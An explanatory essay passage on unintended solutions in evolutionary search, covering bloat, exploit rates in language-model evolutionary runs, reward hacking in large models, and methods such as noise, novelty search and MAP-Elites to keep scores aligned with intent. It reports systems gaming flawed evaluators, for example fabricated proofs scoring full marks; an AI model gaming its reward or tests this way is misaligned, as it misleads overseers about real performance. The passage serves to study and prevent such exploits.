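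The clearest evidence about reachability comes from a task in which the unexpected solution was a good one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots that had to drive towards a light. Each robot had two wheels, two motors and two light sensors, and evolution set the weights that connected the sensors to the wheels. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes the method, in which a population of physical robots breeds while carrying out its task.

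A well-known hand-wired design for a light-seeking robot connects each of its two light sensors to the wheel on the opposite side, so the wheel farther from the light turns faster and steers the robot towards it. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would find this design. Some of their robots drove to the light backwards instead, and others reached it by spinning in loops that drifted towards it.

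Lehman and colleagues report that spinning took up an extremely large part of the space of possible genotypes, while the classic design took up a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance. The geometry of two-wheeled robots makes this plausible. If the wheels are a distance $d$ apart and turn at steady speeds $v_L$ and $v_R$, the robot drives in a circle of radius

$$r = \frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{v_R + v_L}{v_R - v_L}$$

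The robot goes straight only if the two speeds are equal. If each speed is a random number between −1 and 1, they differ by less than 0.1 only about 10% of the time, and the robot drives in a circle in nearly all other cases. This estimate leaves out the sensors, which have to tighten or loosen the circle at the right moments for the robot to approach the light.

Spinning also had practical advantages. It still worked at high motor speeds, when the classic design couldn't correct its course fast enough. It was less affected by differences between individual robots, and spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners. So spinning may have evolved only partly because many genotypes produced it. These results show that a search can favour a kind of solution because it is common, but they don't show that exploits in particular are common.

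The mutations a program allows can also leave useless features in what evolves. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a tiny fin on its back that seemed carefully placed but had no function. The fin had begun as a large random block, which later got in the way of swimming. Krcah's program could shrink a body part but never delete one, so a series of mutations shrank the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

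### What survives mutation

A high score helps a candidate's descendants only if they inherit it. Two candidates with equal scores can differ in how well they spread if mutation damages the children of one more often. In Avida, for example, slower-replicating organisms outcompeted faster ones at high mutation rates because mutations harmed the slower ones less.

When researchers began to evolve computer programs, the programs kept getting longer until the search became very slow, a problem known as bloat. Most of the added code had no effect on what the programs did. According to Lehman and colleagues, it spread because it protected the working code from mutation and crossover.

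Suppose two programs have the same score and the same 20 working instructions, but one also has 80 junk instructions. Every child gets one random mutation, and a mutation in working code ruins the child half the time. The short program has a 50% chance of producing an undamaged child. For the long program, only 20% of mutations hit working code and half of those do harm, so the chance is 90%. If both lines start with the same number of members, the long one will have about 19 times as many undamaged members after five generations, even though its score was never higher.

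This protection depends on each child getting one mutation, however long its program is. If each instruction instead had a fixed chance of mutating, the working code would mutate as often in the long program as in the short one.

Bloat wastes computing time and slows improvement, because most mutations then fall on parts of the genotype that have no effect. Improvement can also stall when the genotype sets its own mutation rate. Lehman and colleagues report a case in which researchers let the rate evolve, expecting better results, and it evolved to zero. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so a line that mutates less loses fewer offspring in the next generation, but it gives up improvements that would have come later. The problem disappeared when selection was not based only on short-term gains in fitness.

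Long programs and low mutation rates earned no points. The error term $E$ describes a wrong score, but here the search would drift towards something the programmer didn't want even if every score were right.

### How often does this happen?

The two collections of anecdotes can't be used to estimate how common unintended solutions are. Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for stories, received 90, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only 11 of its 27 headed entries, some of which contain several stories, come under misspecified fitness functions or bugs. The rest describe legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations or results that resembled biology.

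We also can't calculate a rate from the 90 stories, because nobody counted the experiments that the people who replied had run. The rate would be about one story for every 11 experiments if they had run 1,000 between them, but only about one for every 1,100 if they had run 100,000.

The 2026 sequel has the same limitation. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 newly documented and told by the researchers involved, and the rest taken from interviews, papers and other public accounts. The anecdotes cover machine learning in general, including successes such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The collection mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so most of the cases come from ordinary research, but they don't show how much ordinary research produced no such case.

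Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected "is likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This claim compares kinds of surprise but doesn't establish how often any of them occurs. They suggest a survey of researchers as future work.

#### Biases in the record

The choice of entertaining stories probably makes exploits look more dramatic than they usually are, but publishing habits leave exploits underreported. When an experiment goes wrong, researchers normally fix the fault, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. Lehman and colleagues say that reviewers often penalize papers that depart from this convention. They also say that many exploits had nothing to do with the question under study, and that scientists tend to regard surprise as too subjective for a paper.

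The known cases also leave out exploits that nobody noticed. A creature that falls over instead of walking is easy to spot on video, but a network architecture that won because it learned quickly looks like any other good architecture. Absurd exploits are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases.

In the experiment with alternating food and poison, the experimenters had thought about shortcuts and blocked one of them. Because of hindsight bias, a reader who already knows about the alternation may still conclude that they were careless and that a careful team would rarely have such problems. A fairer test would show people the fitness function and the simulator before they know the result and ask them to predict what would evolve.

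Stories also change as people retell them. Researchers passed on most of these by word of mouth, which Lehman and colleagues call prone to error and loss, so Lehman and colleagues went back to the original scientists. Their account of Thompson's circuit still makes it sound more sensitive to temperature than Thompson's own report does. Dharna and colleagues also tried to verify their stories, and in some cases asked the researchers for new details.

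#### Rates that researchers have measured

Researchers have counted unintended solutions in a few experiments with language models. In Oved and colleagues' evolutionary runs with GPT-5 mini, an exploit had the highest score in 29 of 593 runs, or about 5%. The rate was zero on two of the five tasks and 18% on another, so the average depends mainly on which tasks the researchers chose.

These figures also count different things. The 5% figure covers only the winners of runs, so it doesn't show how far an exploit spread among the other candidates. METR counted faulty tasks in KernelBench instead of exploits, and the study of self-improving code agents counted ordinary overfitting along with exploits.

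These figures don't apply to the older experiments with simulated creatures, circuits and robots. But they show that exploits can be frequent with one evaluator and absent with another, even when the search method and the language model stay the same, so a single rate for evolutionary search would mean little.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

A sceptical programmer might say that unintended solutions need no special theory, because they exploit ordinary mistakes of the kind programmers make, find and fix every day. Feldt's simulator had an overflow, Sakana's evaluation code had a memory fault, and GenProg's test for sorting was incomplete.

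Selection can find exploits without any candidate being cunning. Many of the exploits had a specific cause that someone could identify and fix, and the search then often produced what the researchers wanted. Where a program can check every requirement, as in Oved and colleagues' circle and triangle problems, careful testing may be enough.

But some of the cases involved no programming error, so fixing the code wouldn't have helped. The creatures that fell over did move at the speed the program recorded, and the program correctly calculated the empty network's score from the pump engineer's formula.

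Selection also makes bugs matter more. Suppose a fault affects one candidate in 10,000. An engineer who tests 50 designs has a 0.5% chance of encountering it and would probably discard the odd result. A search that tests 30,000 designs has a 95% chance of encountering it. If the fault raises the score, the search copies the candidate that triggered it, so a bug that would rarely matter in ordinary use becomes the most likely result of the experiment.

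Fixing one fault can also leave another in place, as Punch's physicists found when their corrected model produced a new impossible structure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this is to be expected. They discuss language models trained with rewards, but their reasoning also applies to fitness functions. A score compresses many requirements into one number, so candidates that differ in important ways can score the same. A valid proof and a fabricated one might both get full marks, much as a sorted list and an empty list both passed GenProg's test. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards whichever is easier to produce.

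Wang and colleagues go further and call such exploits inevitable when a system optimises a compressed score. That claim is too strong for the circle and triangle problems, where a short program could check the whole geometric requirement. It is more plausible for a task like "walk", which Sims never fully defined and could judge only by watching what evolved.

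## When is an unanticipated solution a discovery?

Sims had to watch his creatures to judge them, and some of those he kept moved as strangely as those he rejected. Surprise is a poor guide because it depends on what the experimenter expected, while an exploit depends on what the experimenter wanted. Lehman and colleagues likewise separate results that subvert the experimenter's intention or use a bug from "legitimate solutions" that merely go beyond expectations. Two questions help to tell them apart:

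1. Does the result still work where people intend to use it?
2. Would the person who asked for it accept it once they understood how it works?

Feldt's brake controllers fail the first test because a real aircraft would experience the force that the simulator failed to register. The lens more than 20 metres thick might well have focused light as calculated, but it fails the second test because nobody wanted a lens that thick.

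Sometimes a solution looks like an exploit but proves correct when tested. Babak Hodjat used an evolutionary system to find rules that forward a selected input signal, and it returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. His team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they ran the solution on every possible case, it got them all right. The rules relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them, so they could leave some conditions unstated. They might fail on an engine that used a different order, but this matters only if someone wants to use the rules on such an engine.

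### Learning algorithms for particular conditions

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved programs that learn. Each program has one part that sets up its variables, one that makes predictions and one that learns from the correct answers. The instructions come from a list of 65 basic operations, such as adding two vectors or taking an arctangent, and the list includes no ready-made network layers.

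In one set of experiments, the searches started from a simple neural network trained by gradient descent, and the researchers varied the conditions under which the programs had to learn to classify small images. They compared 30 runs of each search with 30 runs of a control. Two of the evolved mechanisms concern the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

| Condition | Control | What evolved | Runs | Control runs |
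|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 examples, each shown 100 times | 800 examples, each shown 100 times | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 800 examples, each shown 10 times | 800 examples, each shown 100 times | A learning rate that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes of image | Two classes | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

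The noise helps because a network that sees the same 80 examples 100 times can simply memorise them. An ordinary unit of this kind outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. The evolved version adds a random number $n$ first:

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; Wx + n)$$

In one program, $n$ has an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.41. A unit with a total of 0.3 then outputs zero about 69% of the time, and a unit with a total of 1.0 does so about 11% of the time. The same example therefore produces a different pattern of activity each time, which makes the example harder to memorise. Dropout, a standard technique that switches units off at random, has a similar effect. Only 8 of the 30 runs evolved the noise, but all eight had few examples. If the number of examples made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 440.

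A shrinking learning rate suits short training because large early steps move the weights most of the way to good values and small later steps let them settle. One evolved program starts with a rate of 0.37 and replaces it with its arctangent after every example. The arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number, so the rate falls to 0.354 after one example, about 0.04 after 800 and about 0.014 after all 8,000.

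Real and colleagues don't know why a learning rate based on the average weight helps with ten classes. The second test is whether someone would accept the result after understanding it, so it is hard to apply here. A person who only wants accurate classifications might accept the result without understanding it.

#### Checking what evolved

When code kept reappearing in separate runs, that suggested it was useful. To check, the researchers removed such code from the evolved algorithms and inserted it into simpler ones. They also took the best algorithm from another experiment, which had started with empty programs, and removed six pieces one at a time, retuning the constants after each removal. Four removals lowered accuracy by 0.16 to 4.11 percentage points, and the other two made no significant difference.

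They also tested that algorithm on images the search had never used. It classified 84.1% of them correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network, and it also beat that network on three other image sets.

Some evolved algorithms failed this kind of test. One set its learning rate to the length of a certain vector, which happened to be a good value on the small tasks used in the search, where 16 numbers described each image, compared with 3,072 for a full image. If each entry in the vector is about 1 in size, its length is √16 = 4 on the small tasks and √3,072 ≈ 55 on the full images, so the learning rate becomes about 14 times as high. Performance could drop dramatically in such cases. The researchers had to read the code to find the line responsible, then replaced it with a tunable constant, which restored the performance.

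### An antenna that flew in space

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed communication antennas for three small satellites. Jason Lohn, who worked on them, told SpaceNews, "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have." The shape didn't matter as long as the antenna was small and light enough, so nearly everything the engineers wanted could go into the fitness score.

The genotype was a series of commands that added a length of wire or changed its direction. A simulator calculated how strongly the antenna would transmit in each direction and how much of the signal would reflect back towards the transmitter. The score was the product of penalties based on these results, which the search tried to minimize. The penalty for reflection stopped falling once the antenna beat the mission's requirement by a clear margin, so a candidate couldn't improve its score by reducing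 reflection further at the expense of its other qualities.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues first evolved an antenna with four identical arms. NASA changed the mission's orbit during the antenna's flight tests, so the antenna also had to transmit nearly straight up. A four-armed antenna sends no signal straight up because of its symmetry. The team switched to a single bent wire, adjusted the fitness function, and had a new prototype within a month.

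Tests in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves confirmed that the new antenna met the requirements. The team also compared evolved antennas with a conventional spiral design that a contractor had produced for the mission. Each satellite carries two antennas, and on a model of the satellite the pairs performed as follows:

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
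| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, while the conventional one took about five. The conventional design came from one contractor, so this doesn't show how evolution compares with antenna engineers in general. But the evolved antenna passes both tests. It worked outside the simulator, and NASA approved it for flight although Linden and colleagues thought an expert would be unlikely to design that shape. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, and according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, their antennas were the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

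Even here, people discovered one requirement only when they tried to build the resulting antennas. Branched antennas were hard to make precisely enough, so the team limited the second search to wires without branches.

### The organism that counted its steps

In Avida, the world of self-copying programs that Ofria used, one organism evolved to measure distance. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues had put the organisms on trails of food to study how memory evolves (*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, 2013). An organism could sense only the cell it stood on, which held food, a cue to turn, or nothing. Its bonus doubled with each new trail cell it reached and halved with each step off the trail.

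The researchers thought that even the best organism would have to take one step past the end, since it had no other way to detect where the trail stopped. But in one of their 50 populations, an organism went along trails that turned right and turned back without stepping off.

The organism's program contains a loop that adds 1 to a stored number after each step. The number starts at 1, and the loop ends when it reaches 128, after 127 steps. The 128 comes from an instruction that copies its own position in the program into memory. A mutation had inserted one instruction ahead of the loop, moving the copying instruction to position 128. Both right-turning trails had exactly 127 steps after the third turn, which the researchers had not intended.

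Lehman and colleagues describe this as a success, in which the organism stops exactly at the trail's end, but the original study also reports failures. When the researchers extended a right-turning trail, the organism turned back too early. It followed an unfamiliar right-turning trail to the end but never finished copying itself, and on an unfamiliar left-turning trail it turned the wrong way at the first turn.

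The step counter fails the first test as a general way of following trails. Like the networks that relied on the alternation of food and poison, it depended on a pattern the researchers had accidentally introduced. Ellefsen and colleagues had to remove their pattern because they needed networks that learned. Grabowski and colleagues wanted to see how complex behaviour can arise from simple programs, so a counter that worked on only a few trails was still a good example. They traced its history back through about 11,000 generations.

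### Walking on elbows and other hard cases

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) presents a way for a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. Before any injury, MAP-Elites searched in a simulator for the fastest gait of each kind. A gait's kind depended on how much of the time each foot touched the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The search found gaits for about 13,000 of them. An injured robot then tried promising gaits from this collection and usually found a good one in about a minute. With a leg missing, it typically reached 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait.

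One of the combinations requires each of the six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. The team thought this was impossible, but the search found a gait for it. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

Ecarlat and colleagues used the same search method to collect ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box. Some of the evolved movements instead struck the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers apart. The fingers then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it to many places.

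In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to guide a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When the researchers watched the arm, they saw that a bug had disabled its main motor. The arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot towards the target. It repeated this until it got there. Presumably friction held the base still during the slow movement but not during the fast one, since turning the elbow through the same angle in a tenth of the time takes about 100 times as much torque.

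Whether each of these results is an exploit or a discovery depends on the purpose. For each result, and for Thompson's circuit, the table gives two possible purposes and the test that the result fails for the less suitable one. The robot entries assume that a real robot could repeat the movements.

| Result | A purpose it serves | A purpose it doesn't serve | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow walking | Moving a robot whose feet are useless | Moving a robot that needs the camera on its back | First |
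| Forced gripper | Carrying boxes with a broken gripper | Finding out what an arm can do without gripping | Second |
| Swinging OSCAR-6 | Reaching targets after the main motor fails | Controlling an arm whose motors all work | First |
| Thompson's circuit | Seeing what evolution does with the physics of one chip | Making a thousand identical copies | First |

OSCAR-6 fails, though the reason is easy to miss. Selection never tested any signals the networks sent to the dead motor, because those signals had no effect. If the motor worked, the same signals could swing the arm in any direction.

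If whether a result counts as a discovery depends on the experimenter's purpose, an experimenter could call almost any result a discovery by choosing the purpose afterwards. The empty pump network, for example, is ideal for someone who wants a very small network that always outputs "no". The second test must therefore use the purpose the experimenter had before the search began.

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Watson and Ficici had a classic design in mind for their light-seeking robots, but the spinning that evolved was sturdier. They could tell because they had real robots to compare. Someone who decides that elbow walking is a useful response to damage has chosen a new goal and still has to test the gait on a damaged robot.

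### Can a search have the discoveries without the exploits?

Dharna and colleagues argue that "the same optimization process drives both" breakthroughs and exploits. A rule that keeps the search close to familiar designs will exclude some exploits but may also exclude the best solution.

In *AutoML-Zero*, the evolved programs could compute their learning rate from anything in memory. This allowed a useful rate that shrinks during training, but also one that depended on the length of a vector and failed on larger images. Requiring a constant learning rate would have ruled out both.

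The antenna team banned branches, which excluded antennas that were hard to build. Its earlier rule that all four arms be identical turned out to exclude every antenna that could meet the new requirements, though nobody could have known this before the orbit changed.

A sensible safeguard can also hide a good solution. Cully and colleagues' real robot used a camera on its top to measure how far it had walked. When the robot flipped over, the measurements could be wrong by several metres, so the researchers counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. This kept a false reading from making a fall look like a very fast gait. But if the real robot had walked well on its elbows, with the camera underneath, it would probably have scored zero too.

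Dharna and colleagues argue that well-chosen objectives, rigorous checks and human judgement can direct the process that produces exploits towards discoveries. A good evaluator can let the search propose strange candidates and reject only those that don't work. For instance, testing the learning algorithms on images of several sizes would penalise a learning rate that suits only one size but still allow one that changes during training.

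This reply is convincing when a measurement can settle the question, as it could for the antenna. It is weaker for elbow walking or the forced gripper, because the same measurements indicate success for one purpose and failure for another. Someone has to decide which purpose counts, and may not think to do so until they have seen the robot on its back.

The timing of the checks also matters. If researchers examine only the winners, an exploit can spread through the population before anyone looks, as happened in Oved and colleagues' transaction-scheduling task.

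## Which methods bring the result closer to the intention?

Researchers usually fix an exploit after the search has found it. They examine the winner, change the score or the simulator to rule out the exploit, and run the search again. Most of the repairs in the earlier cases followed this pattern. Other methods try to keep exploits from winning, or preserve other candidates so that something usable remains if an exploit does win.

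### Patching after inspection

Someone has to watch what a candidate does, because an exploit looks like progress on a graph of scores, as Krcah's flipping poles did. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to observe their simulated solutions regularly and to search, as an adversary would, for ways to exploit design decisions that seem harmless.

Numbers can suggest when to look. Feldt became suspicious when his search succeeded much too soon. Some scores are also plainly impossible. In a common test problem, a program has to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and its score is the sum of their radii. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, and for a given total area the radii add up to the most when all the circles are the same size. This gives

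$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; 26\sqrt{\frac{1}{26\,\pi}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \;\approx\; 2.88$$

A program that reports more than 2.88 is certainly wrong. One that falsely reports 2.7 would pass this check, even though very good packings score only about 2.636.

A patch fixes only the flaw that someone has found. After Punch's physicists ruled out one impossible structure, the algorithm produced another, and Ofria's first fix left a second way to get around the test. When evolved prompts crashed their server, Kramár and colleagues began to count a missing response as a failure. This dealt with the crashes, but they found that surprising failures of this kind were common.

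A clean run after a patch is also weak evidence that no gaps remain. If an exploit wins one run in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of looking fine. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, which is a lot of computing time if each run lasts several days. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run and comparing the optimised score with measurements the search doesn't use. If those lag behind, they recommend finding out why before launching a larger run.

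### Randomising the unreliable parts of a simulator

Patching a simulator requires someone to notice each fault. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed a way to keep controllers from relying on faults that nobody has examined. The alternative was to evolve controllers on real robots, but one team had needed 65 hours to run 100 generations for obstacle avoidance.

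In Jakobi's method, the designer first picks the few interactions that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and models those reasonably well. The rest of the simulation is filler, which the program changes at random from one trial to the next. Fitness is the average over several trials, so a controller that depends on the filler will do well in some trials and badly in others.

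Suppose a sensor returns a value from 0 to 13 when it points in a certain direction, but the designer doesn't know which values are common. If the simulator always returned 7, controllers could come to depend on that value. For example, one controller might score 100 points when the reading is 7 and 20 otherwise, while another scores 80 whatever the reading. With a constant reading of 7, the first controller scores higher. If the simulator instead draws a random whole number from 0 to 13 for each trial, the first averages only about 26 points, and the second scores higher.

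Jakobi tested the method on two robots. The Khepera, a small wheeled robot, had to perform a simple memory task. A robot at the University of Sussex, which hung from an overhead frame, had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. The simulations were little more than look-up tables, but controllers that scored reliably in them also worked on the real robots, even under very noisy conditions. Jakobi later got good results with a robot that had sixteen motors.

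The amount of noise in a simulator affects how closely a real robot's behaviour matches the simulation. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved Khepera controllers in a detailed simulator with different noise levels and loaded them onto the real robot. Simulated and real behaviour matched very closely when the noise level was realistic, but designers of more complicated robots may not know what level is realistic. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, agree that controllers need variable conditions to work outside the simulator, and say that the field still lacks methods for choosing how much to vary those conditions.

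Jakobi says the hardest part is identifying the filler, because most of it gets into the simulation by accident. Ellefsen and colleagues randomised the order of food and poison, as this method recommends, but only after noticing that the order mattered.

Noise also fails if an exploit works in every version of the simulation. Suppose Sims had varied the length of his simulator's time step between 0.001 and 0.01 seconds. Under Euler's method, a part that swings once a second would gain about 4% in energy each second with the shortest step and 48% with the longest. It would gain energy at every step length in that range, so selection would still have favored twitching.

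### Learning which candidates will transfer

Jakobi's controllers met the real robot only after the search had ended. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe an approach that uses the real robot during the search, but only a few times:

1. Evolve controllers in the simulator.
2. Run a few of them on the real robot and measure how closely the real behaviour matches the simulated behaviour.
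3. Fit a statistical model that predicts this match from a description of the controller or its simulated behaviour.
4. Continue the search, favouring candidates with a good predicted match as well as a high score, and repeat the real tests from time to time.

For example, one controller might walk 2 metres in the simulator with a gait that the model predicts will fail on the robot. Another might walk only 1.5 metres, with a gait like those that have already worked. The search keeps the second controller despite its lower score, because a fault in the simulator may explain the first one's extra distance.

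In a longer study, the same three researchers tried the approach on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, they found controllers that worked well in reality after about ten trials on the physical robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combines the approach with a search for many gaits at once. A six-legged robot acquired gaits for walking in different directions, with only a few dozen short tests on the real machine.

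The model is least reliable for behaviour unlike anything the researchers have tested, and a new exploit is likely to be behaviour of that kind. A close match between simulator and robot also doesn't mean that the behaviour is what the researchers wanted. Sims's first creatures were towers that fell over, and a real tower falls much as a simulated one does, so the model would probably have predicted a close match for them.

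### Letting people choose

Another option is to let people do the selecting, since a person would reject a falling tower at a glance. On the website Picbreeder, users evolve pictures that CPPNs draw. A user picks which pictures become parents, the program shows their mutated offspring, and the user picks again, so nobody has to write down what makes a picture good.

Kenneth Stanley, who helped to create the site, started with a picture of an alien's face and soon had a picture of a car, because the eyes had moved down until they looked like wheels. Stanley's workshop slides show the results when a fitness function instead scored pictures by their resemblance to a target that people had already evolved, such as a skull. After 30,000 generations, the results were "terrible". Stanley's explanation is that the skull's ancestors didn't look like skulls, so the fitness function would have rejected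 them. Users had kept those ancestors because they found them interesting for other reasons. Woolley (2012) argues more generally that the intermediate steps towards an objective often don't resemble it.

These results show that people can recognise useful intermediate steps without knowing where they lead. But Stanley had not set out to evolve a car, so the results don't show that people can get a particular outcome they want.

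Selection by people is also slow. Someone who spent five seconds on each of the 20,000 networks in the AmoebaNet search would need nearly 28 hours, and couldn't judge a network by looking at its connections. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve rarely assessed its programs by reading the code, which could be over 1,000 lines long. They relied mostly on score charts, the objects the programs had constructed, and pictures of those objects. They could therefore miss an exploit that doesn't show up in a picture.

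### Novelty search

Stanley's experience with the car led to novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) developed it for deceptive problems, where candidates with rising scores tend to lead to a dead end. The path to a good solution may even pass through worse ones. Lehman and colleagues recount an Avida experiment in which some lines of organisms that evolved a complex logical function had first gone through harmful mutations, two of which halved fitness.

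The experimenter chooses a way to describe behaviour and a measure of distance between two behaviours. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the $k$ nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest neighbour of $x$. Lehman and Stanley call $\rho$ the sparseness, because it is high where few candidates have been. A candidate whose sparseness is above a threshold also joins the archive, so later candidates get little credit for repeating what it did.

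The main test was a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. A neural network evolved by NEAT steered the robot, using six sensors that measured distances to walls and four that gave the direction of the goal. Under the ordinary fitness function, the robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. Under novelty search, the robot's behaviour was defined as the place where it finished, and the difference between two behaviours was the squared distance between their finishing places.

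Suppose the goal is at (10, 4), and three earlier robots finished in a dead end at (9, 1), (10, 1) and (10, 2). The next two robots get the following results, with $k = 3$:

| Robot | Finishing place | Distance from goal | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2) | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| B | (2, 6) | 8.2 | 81 |

Selecting for fitness favours A, which is in the same dead end as the others, while selecting for novelty favours B, which may have found the start of the long way round.

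Lehman and Stanley compared the two methods in several mazes and added a control that selected parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Fitness | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

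In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, a third as many as selecting for fitness, and its networks had about a third as many connections. In the hard maze, selecting for fitness was no better than selecting at random.

#### What it leaves unsolved

Removing two walls from the maze made novelty search almost useless, though selecting for fitness did no better. Robots could then leave the maze and wander in endless directions, and each new finishing place counted as novel. Novelty search works best when the task limits how many different things a candidate can do.

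The result also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour only by its fitness score, robots in different places looked the same if they were equally far from the goal, and only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. The method still worked when the description recorded the robot's position 200 times during each test.

Novelty search mainly helps when the fitness function ranks the best candidate first but the search can't reach it, as in the maze. An exploit is a different problem, because the score itself ranks the wrong candidate first. Novelty search may still help when an exploit keeps the search from reaching something better. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot that falls. A score for distance rewards the longest fall, but once novelty search has tried a few ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright to do anything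 new.

Novelty search does not protect against a faulty simulator. For example, it would have rated NERO's robots as highly novel the first time they climbed a wall. It also needs a test for whether the goal has been reached, so that it can stop, and candidates can exploit that test like any other.

### MAP-Elites

Unlike novelty search, which ignores quality, MAP-Elites looks for the best candidate of each kind. The experimenter chooses a few features that describe a candidate and divides their range into cells. The program then repeatedly copies a candidate from an occupied cell, mutates and scores the copy, and works out which cell the copy belongs to. If that cell is empty, the program stores the copy there. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the existing candidate only if it scores higher.

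An exploit can therefore win its own cell without displacing the solutions in other cells. Suppose Krcah had used MAP-Elites, with a cell for every 10 cm of body height. A jumper 15 cm tall would compete only with creatures between 10 and 20 cm tall, and a flipping pole 70 cm tall would win a different cell. The archive would contain both, and a person could pick the jumper. Cully and colleagues used an archive like this, but chose from it using tests on the injured robot.

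The result depends on which features define the cells. If Krcah had defined cells by number of body parts instead of height, a pole and a jumper with the same number of parts would have shared a cell, and the pole would have won. The score still decides which candidate each cell keeps, so an exploit that any kind of candidate can use, such as an overflow in Feldt's brake simulator, could fill the whole archive. Candidates can also end up in the wrong cells, as puzzles in ACES did when their comments misled the labeller.

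### Selecting for several objectives

The pump engineer's formula combined accuracy and the number of connections into one score, so the size of the penalty for connections determined which network scored highest. Multi-objective selection keeps the two measurements separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search favours candidates that no other candidate dominates, which together form the Pareto front.

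The useful network was more accurate and the empty one had fewer connections, so neither dominates the other. The engineer could choose between them. But the search would never discard the empty network for a useful one, because a network with connections can't dominate one without any. Adding "failures caught" as a third objective wouldn't change this. The engineer would have to set a minimum, such as 30 of the 50 failures, and to do that would first have to think of the missing requirement.

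More objectives also weaken selection. Among 300 random candidates with unrelated objectives, an average of about 6 are on the Pareto front with two objectives, 21 with three and 84 with five. Lehman and Stanley add that these methods can still run into dead ends, and that splitting one objective into several can make a problem easier or harder.

When people can list the requirements, scoring each one separately can work well. To evolve a table, Peter Bentley used separate fitness functions for whether a design had a flat top, stayed upright under a load, and was light enough to carry. According to Lehman and colleagues, his system produced several kinds of table, including one with four legs and one with a small, heavy base. Someone built one of the tables, and it was still in use nearly two decades later.

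### Retesting networks and programs

Architectures and programs are harder to judge by eye than tables, so researchers rely more on additional measurements. Held-out evaluation tests a candidate on data or conditions that weren't used to select it. Pinville, Koos and colleagues explain in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that robot controllers need this test because researchers usually score them in one or a few environments, which doesn't guarantee good performance in a different one.

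The new tests have to differ in the way that matters. Only larger images exposed the evolved learning rate in AutoML-Zero that depended on the length of a vector. A search can include harder tests without giving them to every candidate by testing in stages, as Li and Talwalkar's random search did. With 256 networks at the start, the same scheme works like this:

| Stage | Networks | Epochs each | Total epochs |
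|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 5 | 1 | 256 | 256 |

This takes 1,280 epochs even if every stage starts training from scratch, compared with 65,536 for training all 256 networks for 256 epochs. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve apply the same idea to programs, which must do well enough on the early tests to reach the later ones.

Testing candidates in stages can catch those that do well only on easy tests, but it can't recover a candidate that improves slowly and is discarded at an early stage. In Li and Talwalkar's language experiment, the DARTS architecture did poorly at first, so an early stage could have discarded it.

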